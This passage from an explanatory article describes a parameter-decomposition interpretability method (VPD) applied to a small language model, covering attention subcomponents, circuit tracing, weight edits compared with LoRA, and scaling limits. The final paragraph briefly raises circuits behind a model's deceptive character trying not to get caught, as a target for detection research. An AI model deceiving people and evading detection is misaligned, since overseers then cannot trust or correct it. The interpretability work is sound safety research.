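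A detector like this is useful because "it is" and "he is" tend to introduce different kinds of text. The model's version is crude. It does not distinguish "it is likely" from "it is mine", and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two keys also overlap, though in the phrase "make it probable", key 218 detects the "it" and key 485 does not.

The evidence for this account comes from the weights, the activations and the importance scores. The team left the effect on later layers to future work. They went further with a simpler behaviour, attention to the previous token. Researchers usually assign this to one head, here head 1, but VPD found a query and a key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens, that produce it across several heads. When the team ablated the query, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had shown it,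 while ablating other queries had no visible effect. The same query also combines with a key for punctuation and line breaks to find the last boundary in the text. So a behaviour can span several heads that also take part in other behaviours. Researchers had suspected this but could not easily separate the behaviours.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The team also traced predictions through the whole model. In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with a probability of 0.586. To find out why, they trained new importances for this one prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible.

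Without random or worst-case scaling, the team needed only six subcomponents. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six on, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the optimiser partly switched the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included worst-case scaling kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

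The six were enough to produce the word, but they left out the computations that suppress other answers. The team suspects that many published circuits have the same fault, since researchers usually find them by switching everything else off and checking whether the model still gives the answer.

Whether that criticism is fair depends on whether worst-case scaling is a reasonable test here. With a single prompt, the optimiser can tune its values to that prompt, which the team wanted to avoid in training. They tried to limit this by letting it act only on subcomponents that were already important for some part of the prompt. A second example better supports the test. For the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. When the team removed the relevant second-layer attention outputs from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing them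 from the circuit gave a similar 0.021 under worst-case scaling, but almost 1 under the usual, less strict test, which switches off everything outside the circuit.

Even the graph of 150 does not explain the prediction. Its connections are estimated from gradients, which are unreliable when a softmax is saturated, and they show how strongly one part affects another but not what function connects them. The team followed the main paths and did not try to understand the rest.

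### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change only that job. The team tested this on emoticons. In the third layer, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the reading direction of one of them and replaced its writing direction with the one that makes the token "o" more likely. Without further training, the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

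They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained the LoRAs to predict "o" after the same characters and to leave the surrounding text unchanged. A LoRA trained on 10 examples did less damage than the edit to the 20 tokens on either side, but more to other text. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did less damage than the edit to both.

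The experiment doesn't fully support Goodfire's description of the edited model as one that "predicts all emoticons as shocked faces". The team measured the probability of "o" only on tokens where the edited subcomponent was active, and five other subcomponents also respond to emoticons. They also chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. They see the method as promising where labelled examples are scarce or where people need to understand the change. The LoRAs also relied on the decomposition, because the team used the subcomponent to find their training examples. Finding such examples may prove as useful as the direct edit.

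The team proposes several other ways to combine parameter decomposition with fine-tuning, but has not yet reported results for them. Researchers could decompose only the difference that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, or express each training step as a change to known subcomponents to see what the model learns from it. They could also train a LoRA that can only read or write along the directions of chosen subcomponents.

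### Ready for larger models?

When they announced the work, the developers called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" to use at scale on models people care about. Goodfire was more cautious in its summary and thought it would probably need further iteration.

VPD works on a real language model, including its attention layers, which had not been shown for APD or SPD. But the Llama model in Apollo's probe study has about a thousand times as many weights as this one. Each training step of the decomposition took several runs of the model and used a much larger importance network, which the team expects to grow with the model. At least three settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model. Decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text would save computation, but it would miss any mechanism the model does not use on that text.

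How subcomponents interact is also unresolved. Neurons combine the outputs of many subcomponents nonlinearly, so knowing what each subcomponent responds to is not enough to know what they compute together. The team measured how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons on the same token. In the first layer, many of the strong interactions were within groups or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. That would make the problem more manageable, but the team called the measure crude and the evidence preliminary.

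An outside reader of the announcement asked whether VPD relies on each part being needed for only a small share of tokens. The reader worried that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind a deceptive character trying not to get caught, might be active much of the time in a chat-trained model. One of the developers answered that VPD can find parts in constant use, as the previous-token pair shows, but would have trouble separating many circuits that the model uses on every token if they are in the same layer. In theory, VPD should separate two very common circuits unless the model always uses them together. The developer did not know whether it could do so in practice yet.
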